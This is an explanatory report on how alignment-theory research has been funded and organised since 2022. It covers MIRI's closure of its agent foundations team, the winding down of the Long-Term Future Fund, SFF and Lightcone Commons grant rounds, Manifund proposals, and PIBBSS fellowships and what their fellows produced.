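# Small institutes, fellowships and conferences for alignment theory since 2022

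## What is alignment theory, and who paid for it before its main backers withdrew?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Alignment theory uses mathematics and conceptual argument to work on this problem. A theorist takes a notion such as "agent", "goal" or "trust", looks for an exact definition, and tries to prove what must be true of every system that fits it. Most researchers in the field instead take an existing language model, train it or examine its internals, and measure what it does. Such an experiment can show whether a particular model deceives its users in a particular setting. Theorists want results that would also cover systems nobody has built yet, including ones too capable for their makers to test safely.

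Few people work on alignment theory. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time workers are adjusting the output of existing models, compared with three on Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical programme and between one and ten on each of several other theoretical topics. Each entry took only about two hours to compile, so the estimates are rough, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if they are off by a good deal.

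### Four lines of theory

Agent foundations is the search for exact definitions and theorems about agents, goals, optimisation and trust between agents. A typical question is under what conditions an AI system that can rewrite its own code, or build a more capable successor, will keep its goals in the new version. To check that the goals will be kept, the system would have to reason reliably about a reasoner at least as strong as itself, but results in logic going back to Kurt Gödel limit how far a formal system can prove its own soundness.

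Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, covers models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Bayesian learning favours solutions with low free energy, which Watanabe showed is roughly nL + λ log n for n data points, where L is the solution's average error and λ, the learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity. As n grows, the error term dominates, so a learner can jump from a simple solution to a more accurate but more complex one. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, want to know whether they can detect such jumps during training and so predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Watanabe's result is about Bayesian learning, and it is not yet known how far it applies to the way engineers train networks.

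Computational mechanics, a field from physics, studies how much an observer must remember about a random process to predict it as well as possible. For example, if every 1 in a stream of digits is followed by a 0, and a fair coin decides what follows each 0, an ideal predictor needs to remember only the last digit, so two internal states are enough. Language models also predict sequences, and the founders of Simplex, a research organisation, ask whether training gives these models the internal states that an ideal predictor would need.

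The learning-theoretic agenda is Kosoy's programme for a mathematical theory of agents, built on statistical and computational learning theory. Standard performance guarantees for a learner assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition that an agent smaller than the world containing it cannot expect to meet. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to find guarantees that such an agent can still have. It lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions and rates a plan by its worst expected result over the set.

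### Why outsiders find the work hard to judge

Researchers in agent foundations run almost no experiments, and many outsiders take that as a bad sign. Altair (2025) defends the practice in *Agent foundations*, arguing that powerful artificial agents do not exist, that building one to study it would be reckless, and that today's models do not show the behaviour in question. Altair argues that researchers already have the data they need but do not understand them. He compares the field to the theory of computation, which Alan Turing founded in a 1936 paper without needing experiments, before the machines were built.

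In a reply longer than the essay, one commenter asked why anyone should trust a theory about future systems if it has no consequences that can be checked on humans, who are agents, or on current models, which are at least partly agents. The commenter also suspected that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, and added that computation may be an unusually tidy subject. Another reader responded with Einstein's thought experiments on simultaneity and Szilard's analysis of Maxwell's demon, and noted that most experiments come to nothing too. The first commenter was not persuaded, because physicists went on to test those ideas against observation.

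A funder has to decide while that argument is still open. An experimental group can usually show a measurement within months, while a theorist may show nothing for years before producing a theorem. The theorem's value depends on whether the definitions behind it capture the right thing, which few people outside the subfield can judge.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which advises the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on their giving, made an unusually thorough attempt to evaluate the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was considering a large grant to the Berkeley institute, then the centre of agent foundations. It asked four advisers and eight academics to read recent MIRI papers, and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about a hundred hours studying the research programme. The readers mostly thought the papers were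 difficult but not striking, with one clear exception. The advisers guessed that the work as a whole was about what a bright doctoral student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They were especially doubtful that it would help if deep learning led to transformative AI within two decades.

MIRI had warned beforehand that busy readers would be unimpressed by its research, whether or not it was good, unless they could discuss it at length. If that was true, Open Philanthropy's verdict revealed little about the research's quality. But the warning could also excuse any unfavorable verdict, and Open Philanthropy had no easy way to tell whether it was true. Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment.

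Smaller funders had the same trouble. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collects donations and makes small grants to individuals and new projects, supported Kosoy's work with $100,000. Oliver Habryka explained the decision in the fund's April 2023 payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He had engaged little with the core of the agenda and had found nobody who could explain it clearly, so he relied on good references and the quality of Kosoy's remarks in other discussions. That is a defensible way to back an established researcher, but a newcomer with an equally dense idea and no references would have had a much harder time getting funded.

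### Who paid before 2022

For most of the 2010s, MIRI was one of the few places that paid people to work on agent foundations, which it made its main focus in 2013. It hired researchers as employees, so they could work on one problem for years without applying for funding every few months.

MIRI's income came partly from a broad base of supporters. Its 2016 fundraiser collected $589,248 from 251 donors, against yearly expenses of somewhat under $2 million. Open Philanthropy's contribution then grew quickly, despite the lukewarm review. It announced $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), aiming to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, and a further $2.65 million over two years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). In April 2020 MIRI (2020) reported its largest grant so far, $7.7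 million over two years, of which $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

The accounts in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) show how concentrated the support had become:

| Item, 2020 | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI's expected spending | slightly above $7.4 million |
| Received from Open Philanthropy | $4.38 million |
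| Received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $903,000 |
| Received from all other contributors | about $1.1 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) holds periodic rounds in which it recommends grants for a few large donors to make. Open Philanthropy alone covered about 59% of what MIRI spent. From 2017, MIRI's largest effort was a mostly unpublished research project separate from agent foundations, so the totals overstate how much money went to theory in the narrow sense.

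Small grants also funded work outside MIRI. The LTFF gave Alexander Turner $30,000 in 2020 to study when and why AI designs seek power over their surroundings, and another $30,000 in 2021 to work on a formal account of how to avoid side effects. Kosoy had a grant of roughly $100,000 at the end of 2020 and then the one that Habryka described, which paid half of a two-year stipend. MIRI paid the other half. The small-grant system also depended partly on large donors. According to Bergal and colleagues, Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022.

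### How the backers withdrew

MIRI's turn away from research began with that separate project, which aimed to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without the usual method of training networks by gradient descent. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote in the MIRI update that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not say whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon they feared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human abilities, might arrive.

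This verdict was not about agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, both pieces of theory, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames are a formalism in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide up the situation, whereas older models take that boundary as given.

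The broader change came in January 2024, when MIRI (2024) published a new strategy. Its leaders now thought it very unlikely that alignment research could advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. They had also been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI would therefore probably put policy and public communication ahead of research, though research would continue. Most of its researchers had answered an internal poll the previous autumn, and their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. One member attached a dissent, arguing that research remained MIRI's real advantage in the medium and long term and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to supply regulators with theoretical frameworks.

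Five months later, MIRI announced in its newsletter that the agent foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue their work independently. Abram Demski, another member of the team, has worked without a permanent employer since. The stated reason was that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results soon enough, given how fast AI was advancing.

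The alternatives MIRI's leaders had considered included assigning the team to different problems and making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives donations and handles the administration for a project that runs itself. Donors would have given money specifically for the group, as they did for AI Impacts, a forecasting research project that MIRI already hosted. This would have kept the researchers together without drawing on MIRI's general budget. The leaders rejected sponsorship and said in the newsletter only that they thought separation made the most sense. A MIRI employee later added in an online discussion that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but described the field's existence as a net good.

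MIRI did not give a shortage of money as a reason, and in December 2024 it reported just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). In a discussion of MIRI's fundraiser a year later (MIRI, 2025), one employee, speaking only personally, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought the failed research push had also been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

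Other funding had meanwhile become scarcer. The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. The exchange collapsed in November. The fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on the 10th and told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

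The shock reached small funders within weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that the fund would have refused 28% of the grants it made earlier that year under the new standard. By July 2023 the fund held a little under $1 million, about one month's spending, while applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month.

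Open Philanthropy narrowed its scope in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decided to leave a handful of sub-causes and, by default, to enter no new ones. The sub-causes it left made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. Open Philanthropy said it would apply a higher bar to grants that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention, and called its heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Good Ventures reopened a few of the areas in October 2025. The 2024 announcement did not name alignment theory among the areas being dropped, so it is poor evidence of a specific cut to theory funding.

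### The organisations that took up the work

No single employer has taken MIRI's place. Arb Research lists various backers for the surviving theoretical programmes, including SFF, Coefficient Giving and the Astera Institute, a private science funder. Governments have also started to contribute. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its partners have assembled £27 million for many kinds of alignment research. Much of the day-to-day support for theorists comes through four small organisations. One of them is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), now called Principles of Intelligence.

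| Organisation | Began | Size | Main activity | Length of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | 2021 | Small staff, with a new group of fellows each year | Brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety | About three months for fellows; six to twelve for affiliates, the established researchers it pays |
| Dovetail | 2024 | Alex Altair and a handful of fellows | Mathematics of agents | A few months per fellow |
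| Simplex | 2024 | Two founders at first, a small team since | Computational mechanics applied to neural networks | Staff posts, for as long as grants last |
| ILIAD | 2024 | Around a hundred people at a conference | Conferences and courses on alignment theory | Days for a conference, weeks for a course |

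## How do theorists without an employer pay for their work?

Abram Demski had worked full-time on MIRI's agent foundations team for seven years when MIRI closed it in June 2024. A little over a month later, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to the closure, and then to looking for jobs and applying for grants.

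A proposal Demski drafted for December 2024 was later posted as *Understanding Trust* on Manifund, a website where people publicly seek funding for their projects. He has a doctorate in computer science and could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere. He asked for 60% of that, or $124,800 for a year, plus $19,200 for health insurance for himself and a dependant. The total was $144,000, though he thought he could manage on $100,000 with some compromises.

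By then he had tried most of the funding routes open to an individual. In the summer he had applied to the LTFF and SFF. SFF gave him a $10,000 speculation grant, a quick payment made before the full evaluation, which covered less than four weeks of his budget. SFF then rejected his application. Months later, the LTFF had still not given him a definite answer. He had also opened a Patreon page, where supporters pledge a monthly sum, because he preferred that to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters to make up a salary, even if they all pledged at the highest level. The page brought in about $2,000 a month, a sixth of what he needed.

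A private donor, whom Demski found by other means, eventually offered him $100,000. They spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer it, and settled on Manifund. By January 2026, when he wrote *Understanding trust project update*, Demski had secured grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for money for 2027.

By the time he found a donor, the two funds he had first applied to had given him only $10,000 between them. He knew of nobody else still working on his main problem, apart from students he planned to take on. If he had accepted a job at $100 an hour, that line of research might well have stopped.

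The problem, known as tiling, is to find which properties an agent will choose to keep when it modifies itself or builds a successor. Theorists have a simple tiling result for one decision theory, but it covers only an agent that knows exactly what its successor will do. Demski wants results for agents that trust a successor without predicting it in detail, as people trust a chess program to win without foreseeing its moves.

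Demski has published two papers on this since leaving MIRI, both through ILIAD. The first, *Understanding Trust*, treats self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain. The second, *Communication & Trust*, drops that assumption and has the agent estimate some chance that any action will disrupt its computation. Demski calls the second paper an incremental improvement. He had drafted the first in 2024, so in 2025, the funded year, he finished that paper, wrote the second, and published a post every day in November. That is a reasonable year for a theorist, but he named slow progress as the biggest problem with this research and wrote that such abstract work often takes decades to reach an application.

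### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For years the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was an obvious place to apply for someone with a research idea and no employer. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that runs it, says the LTFF has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was about $42,000, which would have been enough to pay Demski for three and a half months.

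*Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, by a former chair of the fund, counts 878 applications and 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023, a success rate of 30%. The rate in 2020 was 16%.

AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, ran out of money while it waited for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to decide on its application. Its organiser was burnt out by then and gave up. The organiser learned only afterwards that the LTFF was itself short of money, and that it would already have rejected the project if it had been below the fund's normal standard. A donor who could have paid for a whole year had also held back, assuming from the delay that the LTFF's managers had doubts. The organiser thought that better communication would have been an easier improvement than faster decisions.

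EA Funds stopped processing new grants from 1 June to 31 July during one reorganisation, so anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least August, regardless of how much money the fund had.

The LTFF is now closing. Its managers decided in 2026 to step back, and one of them explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Other funders now make many similar grants, and the managers see more valuable uses for their own time. The manager also wrote that some of the most exciting grants, including some to individuals, were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, so the manager had begun to limit which ones to consider. It is therefore harder for a charity to fund an independent theorist than an institute, even when the reviewers like the research.

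The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had about $3.7 million left. Its managers planned to distribute three-quarters of this to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Applicants who had agreed to share their pending LTFF applications with other funders did not need to reapply through Lightcone Commons. The managers promised to answer all pending applications, but new applicants have to apply elsewhere.

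The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from individuals at any time. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it began with about $1 million, so it could make only a handful of that size before raising more. EA Funds says it prioritises quick answers but has not yet committed to a deadline, and it warned that the first few months would be slower. The new fund may also suit theorists less well than the old one did, because its managers want to help people start things. They expect a great deal of new philanthropic money and think the field has too few organisations to absorb it. A theorist who wants a fourth year of salary to work on the same problem can apply, but does not fit that aim well.

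### Finding one convinced evaluator

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes larger awards, but more slowly. For its main 2026 round, it set a deadline of 22 April, planned to announce the results in September, and expected to pay before the end of the year. It estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20–40 million in total, across causes that now include climate change and animal welfare. Individuals must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply.

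Speculation grants are meant to shorten the wait. A group of trusted people can approve them at any time of year, and an application needs one to guarantee it a place in the full round. According to guidance from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. Charities then usually receive the money in about 20 working days, although financial checks can add one to three months.

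In the full round, each evaluator states how valuable it would be to give each applicant a first sum, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. The main funder, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, rates the evaluators in the same way, and software calculates the grants from all these ratings. SFF designed the method to favour projects that at least one evaluator is keen to fund over projects that everyone mildly likes. That should help alignment theory, which few people can judge, because a theorist needs to convince only one evaluator.

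The 2025 round was generous to several independent theorists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* includes these awards:

| Recipient | Speculation grant | Recommended after the full round |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $20,000 | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $200,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 |
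| CORAL (Vanessa Kosoy's group) | $50,000 | $140,000 |

The larger figure in each row is the total, because SFF deducts the speculation grant from the final award but does not ask for the difference back if the grant was larger. Even the smallest of these totals is close to what Demski wanted for a year, and he had asked the same fund only a year earlier. Evaluators change from round to round, so a refusal may depend as much on who read the application as on the work.

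Sam Eisenstat, who received the most, also worked at MIRI. Demski says condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, gives him most of his hope that theorists will soon be able to properly define notions such as agency and alignment. Half of Eisenstat's award goes through MIRI, whose leaders decided in 2024 not to be the fiscal sponsor for the whole agent foundations team. The announcement, which lists most but not all of the awards, does not mention Scott Garrabrant.

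Nate Soares, whose pessimism about this kind of theory had contributed to the team's closure, was one of the twelve evaluators. SFF publishes only combined figures for each group of evaluators, so outsiders cannot tell whether he supported any of the theorists. The theorists could get funding without his support if another evaluator was keen enough.

Getting anyone to read closely is harder. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an SFF evaluator four times, described the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Evaluators had a nominal 30 hours for over 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. Nobody can assess a new mathematical framework in nine minutes, or even thirty, so evaluators will have to rely on what they already know about the applicant. This favours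 people like Wentworth and Eisenstat over someone with an equally good idea and no reputation.

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, uses the same basic method but tries to remove some of these obstacles. Applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, and add some logistical details. Evaluators may ignore applications outside their interests. Individuals can apply without first finding a fiscal sponsor, because the platform will provide sponsorship if it judges their work to be charitable.

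Several funders can also share a grant. Suppose one funder has a budget of $10 million and is willing to give a theorist up to $100,000, while another has a budget of $5 million and is willing to give the same theorist up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, in proportion to their budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The platform aims to hold a round every three months and to answer applicants about two months after each deadline. Funders then have up to two months to pay. Someone who just missed the first deadline, on 23 August 2026, would therefore hear in late January 2027 and could go seven months without income, which is not much better than with SFF. For urgent cases, selected grantors can pay out small sums at once from budgets that funders give them, much like speculation grants. The platform has made its first-round decisions. Habryka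 had expected funders to provide $15–25 million for that round.

These routes overlap, so someone who applies to both SFF and Lightcone Commons is partly asking the same people for money. Tallinn, who funds SFF's rounds, also offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round, on condition that others put in as much. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both signed up as evaluators for that round.

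### Why CORAL raised nothing on Manifund

Manifund has no committee or application rounds. Applicants post public proposals that anyone can comment on or fund. Each proposal describes the planned work, the budget, the team, any other funding and how the project might fail. Manifund also has regrantors, who each award a budget from a larger donor at their own discretion. If a regrantor likes a proposal, the applicant can have an answer within days, but nobody has to reply, and some proposals may get no response. In 2025 Manifund handled roughly $6 million in 234 grants, an average of about $26,000.

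CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, consists of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel and works on the learning-theoretic agenda. In the proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for enough money to employ a third researcher for about a year. The proposal raised $0 and received no comments.

In the first of three research areas, CORAL studies how a learner can exploit a world built from reusable parts to learn with exponentially less data and computation. Such a theory might explain why deep learning generalises so well. The second area extends reinforcement learning theory to agents that reason about their own thinking and have to avoid irreversible mistakes.

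The last area concerns situations with several agents. The usual guarantees hold only if each learner has a hypothesis that contains the others, which is generally impossible when the learners are similarly complex. Theorists call this the grain of truth problem. Kosoy and Appel hope to avoid it with infra-Bayesianism, whose hypotheses do not need to describe the other agents exactly.

A donor would need a good deal of background to assess any of this, and Kosoy summed up the group's track record in a single sentence. The proposal also had no candidate for the job, and Kosoy listed failure to find a suitable researcher as the first way the project might fail, so donors would have been paying for a search as well as for research. A year's salary is also several times the average Manifund grant. Any of these factors might explain the result without implying that the research is bad.

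CORAL did have money from elsewhere. The roughly $400,000 it had spent in the previous year came from the LTFF, MIRI, SFF, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and a donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random, chooses where the whole sum goes. The LTFF and MIRI had made their grants to Kosoy personally.

Having five sources of funding means a lot of applications and reports for a group of two, but also that no single refusal would close CORAL. Some of the money will be hard to replace. The LTFF is closing, and CORAL can't count on winning a lottery. The 2025 SFF award would cover only about four months of CORAL's spending. Kosoy was therefore looking for a third researcher when pay for the first two was not secure for long either.

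### Theory inside larger training programmes

Newcomers to alignment theory rarely have the track record these funders look for, and some build one in a training programme. Two such programmes have taken on theorists, and MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the more selective. It pays trainees to work full-time and in person with an established mentor for about three months. Most of its mentors work on current models, but Kosoy has supervised theory projects there. Demski was due to mentor in the summer of 2026, though MATS had not accepted him the year before.

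AI Safety Camp is online and part-time, so participants can keep a job or continue a degree. Its organisers let little-known researchers lead projects if they have a reasonable plan and can explain how it might reduce the risk from AI. One former participant guessed that the camp costs about a fiftieth as much as MATS. Sceptics have questioned the quality of its research. The organisers answer that they deliberately take people whom MATS would miss, and some of those people later get into MATS.

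The camp is also short of money. SFF recommended $200,000 for it in 2025, but $110,000 of that depended on the organisers raising an equal amount from other donors by the end of March 2026.

Demski's project is good evidence that the camp can work for theory. In spring 2025, he mentored four people individually for three months and gave weekly talks that others could attend. Two of the four, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, and the weekly meetings continued after the camp ended. The camp gives project leads extra help with their research but no salary, so Demski still had to raise his own pay elsewhere.

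## What does PIBBSS offer, and what have its fellows produced?

PIBBSS recruits researchers from outside AI safety. A typical fellow is a neuroscientist, physicist, biologist or philosopher who has a doctorate or will soon finish one, and who has done little or no work on AI safety. PIBBSS pays fellows to spend a few months applying what they know to AI safety, usually with a mentor who works in the field.

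Brains, ant colonies, evolution and markets all solve hard problems without anyone designing the solutions, and whole disciplines study how. The founders of PIBBSS bet that some of this knowledge would carry over to advanced AI. In their review of the first fellowship, the organisers describe this bet and warn that natural systems and AI designs may differ in ways that undermine a comparison. They also see no value in mixing disciplines for its own sake.

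Matthew Lutz, a fellow in 2023, had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants. Each ant is simple, but a colony can do things nobody would predict from watching a single ant. Lutz ran experiments to test whether a group of language models might likewise develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks.

Only part of this counts as alignment theory. Some PIBBSS fellows prove theorems, while others run experiments or write about law. In a funding proposal on Manifund, PIBBSS agreed with MIRI and similar groups that safety guarantees will need new scientific concepts, but put more weight on testing those concepts against current models.

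### From a summer programme to an institute

Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded PIBBSS in 2021. The first fellowship followed in summer 2022, with a grant from the LTFF. PIBBSS's announcement of the fellowship, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, lists existential-risk groups in Switzerland and at Stanford and a research centre at Charles University in Prague among the partners.

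Nora Ammann ran PIBBSS until spring 2024, when she joined a safety programme at ARIA, the British government funder. As she explained in *New executive team and board PIBBSS*, two colleagues took over jointly. Lucas Teixeira, who had joined about eight months earlier, led research, and Dušan Nešić continued to run operations, as he had since 2022. Teixeira was still co-director for research in mid-2025.

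Ammann became president of a new board. Its other members included Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel of Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor and former fellow. By January 2026 PIBBSS had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but it kept the old name for the fellowship.

### What it pays, and for how long

The summer fellowship is PIBBSS's oldest programme and reaches the most people. In 2026 PIBBSS added a winter fellowship in Cape Town, planned for about 20 researchers. PIBBSS also supports a few people for longer periods.

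| Programme | Length | Pay | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month plus housing support | London |
| Winter fellowship, 2026–27 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month plus accommodation, workday meals and a return flight | Cape Town |
| Affiliate programme | 6 to 12 months | $6,000–10,000 a month | Flexible |
| Postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute | 2 years | 70,000–90,000 Canadian dollars a year | Toronto |

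There are also reading groups, workshops and a six-week mathematics residency run with Iliad.

PIBBSS launched its affiliate programme in January 2024 for people who could already direct their own research. It offered a salary of $5,000 a month for full-time work and expected to hire two to six people in the first six months. Affiliates also got regular calls with a member of staff about their research, and money for conferences and computing. They had to write a report every quarter and attend quarterly retreats. After six months, PIBBSS would decide whether to extend the support to a year. The organisers hoped the programme would eventually support researchers long term and include some permanent posts.

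The affiliate programme grew to six affiliates, and the pay went up. At the top rate an affiliate earns $120,000 a year, close to the $124,800 salary that Abram Demski asked for after leaving MIRI. This makes the programme the closest thing PIBBSS has to an ordinary research job for a theorist. But in March 2026 PrincInt stated on its *Affiliate Program* page that it was not actively enrolling anyone new, though people could leave a general application in case it expanded.

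The posts with the Fields Institute, a centre for mathematical research in Toronto, last longer. Two years is enough for a mathematician to fail at one approach and try another, which a summer rarely allows. The advertised topics all concern the mathematics of how neural networks work:

- Mean field theory, which describes a very large network by the average effect of its parts.
- Data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.
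- Renormalisation, a method from physics for working out which details of a system still matter when one looks at it on a larger scale.
- The geometry of the landscape of errors that a network moves through as it learns.

The positions would suit someone who works on singular learning theory but not someone who wants to define trust between agents, so they do little to replace the agent foundations jobs lost at MIRI.

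### Choosing fellows and finding them mentors

Applicants for the winter fellowship sent a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, and could include samples of their work. They did not need a project at the start. PIBBSS planned up to three rounds of interviews, in which staff would discuss an applicant's interests, help develop a project and look for a suitable mentor. The deadline was 20 July 2026, and PIBBSS promised decisions by the middle of September.

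Applicants do not need a doctorate, but the organisers have become warier of inexperienced ones. In 2022 the fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure than the programme gave them. The fellowship is still meant to take more chances on people than the affiliate programme, where selection depends on the research tastes of the staff who will support the work.

Mentors are scarce at PIBBSS, as they are throughout the field. In 2023 it had 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two, while a handful of fellows worked without one. Ammann and Nešić allowed this only if they liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work alone. They judged afterwards that it had gone well. PIBBSS lists Demski and John Wentworth, both theorists, among its past mentors, and Vanessa Kosoy signed up to mentor in summer 2026.

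MATS, the larger training programme, does its matching differently. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in a comment on the PIBBSS proposal that MATS picks people to suit what established mentors want, not for their own research ideas. He thought PIBBSS was better placed to develop researchers who connect theory with experiment and sometimes start a new line of work. He also thought such people ideally need 12 to 24 months of training, and that ten weeks at MATS was too short. A PIBBSS fellowship is only a few weeks longer.

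### What the first two cohorts did

The 2022 fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. It lasted 12 weeks, paid $3,000 a month and was mostly remote, with an optional shared office in Prague. Beforehand, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk.

PIBBSS judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. It also thought the programme had substantially changed what 12 of them did or knew, since many had barely heard of the alignment problem before. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

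The organisers complained mainly that little of the progress had been written up in a form others could read. Many fellows had academic careers to consider and aimed for journal papers, which take longer than posts on a research forum. The delay is inconvenient for a funder trying to decide within months whether to pay for another round, even if it makes the papers better.

About a quarter of the work in 2022 was in agent foundations, with roughly five fellows on four projects. Projects in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made progress more consistently than the rest, and about half of them gained real momentum. Projects meant to help align current kinds of machine learning did worse. A philosopher or decision theorist already knows much of the vocabulary of agent foundations, but a biologist who wants to say something useful about training a neural network first has to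 work out what in the network corresponds to what in an organism. Most of the fellows who managed this already knew some machine learning.

That is encouraging for anyone hoping to recruit theorists from other sciences, but four projects are a small sample. The organisers added that this theory mostly benefits AI safety indirectly.

In 2023 PIBBSS required each fellow to write reports at the start, middle and end of the program, and asked them to say how their plan might fail. It brought everyone to Prague for the second half and finished with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The average fellow had about three years more research experience than in 2022, and Ammann and Nešić were considerably happier with the research.

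Guillaume Corlouer tested whether the predictions of singular learning theory also hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on random samples of data. Corlouer simulated this process on toy models with one or two dimensions, where every region the parameters pass through is visible. The theory's predictions held when training moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, where many parameter settings are equivalent. They seemed to fail when training got stuck in a singular region, which gives some idea of where the theory may need changing.

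Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, even if later information makes another action look better. Soto wanted an algorithm that would extend this to mathematical facts the agent works out for itself. The resulting algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones. Soto also identified which properties conflict, so others need not look for an algorithm that has them all.

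Demski, commenting on Soto, gave a 20% chance that the fellow would clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment. That is extraordinary praise for someone after a summer. Demski is one of the few people qualified to judge such work, but the estimate is one person's guess about a career and a poor measure of what the fellowship achieved.

Another mentor reported learning a fellow's theorem about when an agent would choose to keep its own way of making decisions. The weaker form of this property is equivalent to dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent carries out the plans it made earlier. The fellow also found exact conditions for a stronger form. The result is close to Demski's own problem of what an agent will preserve when it modifies itself, and suggests that three months can be enough for a well-defined piece of mathematics.

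The best-known result of that summer was a paper by Weil, then new to AI safety, on how American courts could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. A disaster big enough to ruin the developer, or to leave nobody to sue, would never lead to full compensation. Weil therefore proposed punitive damages in smaller cases to make up for this, along with strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence. Weil has continued to work on AI policy.

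### The 2024 fellows

In 2024 the fellowship moved to LISA, the shared office for AI safety researchers in London, for the full three months. PIBBSS lists 12 fellows, one of them part-time. They were more senior on average than the 2023 fellows, and more of them worked on current AI systems.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, also worked on singular learning theory. Watanabe's approximation for the free energy of a solution, nL + λ log n, leaves out smaller terms. They matter little when there is a lot of data, but they can determine which of two solutions with the same error and complexity is favored. Liokumovich derived some of these terms. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard rule for choosing a learner's starting probabilities that does not depend on how one labels the parameters. The usual version gives zero density to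 singular points, which are the ones this theory is about. Liokumovich planned to keep working with researchers in the area and perhaps to supervise doctoral students on it, which could give the field a small university group.

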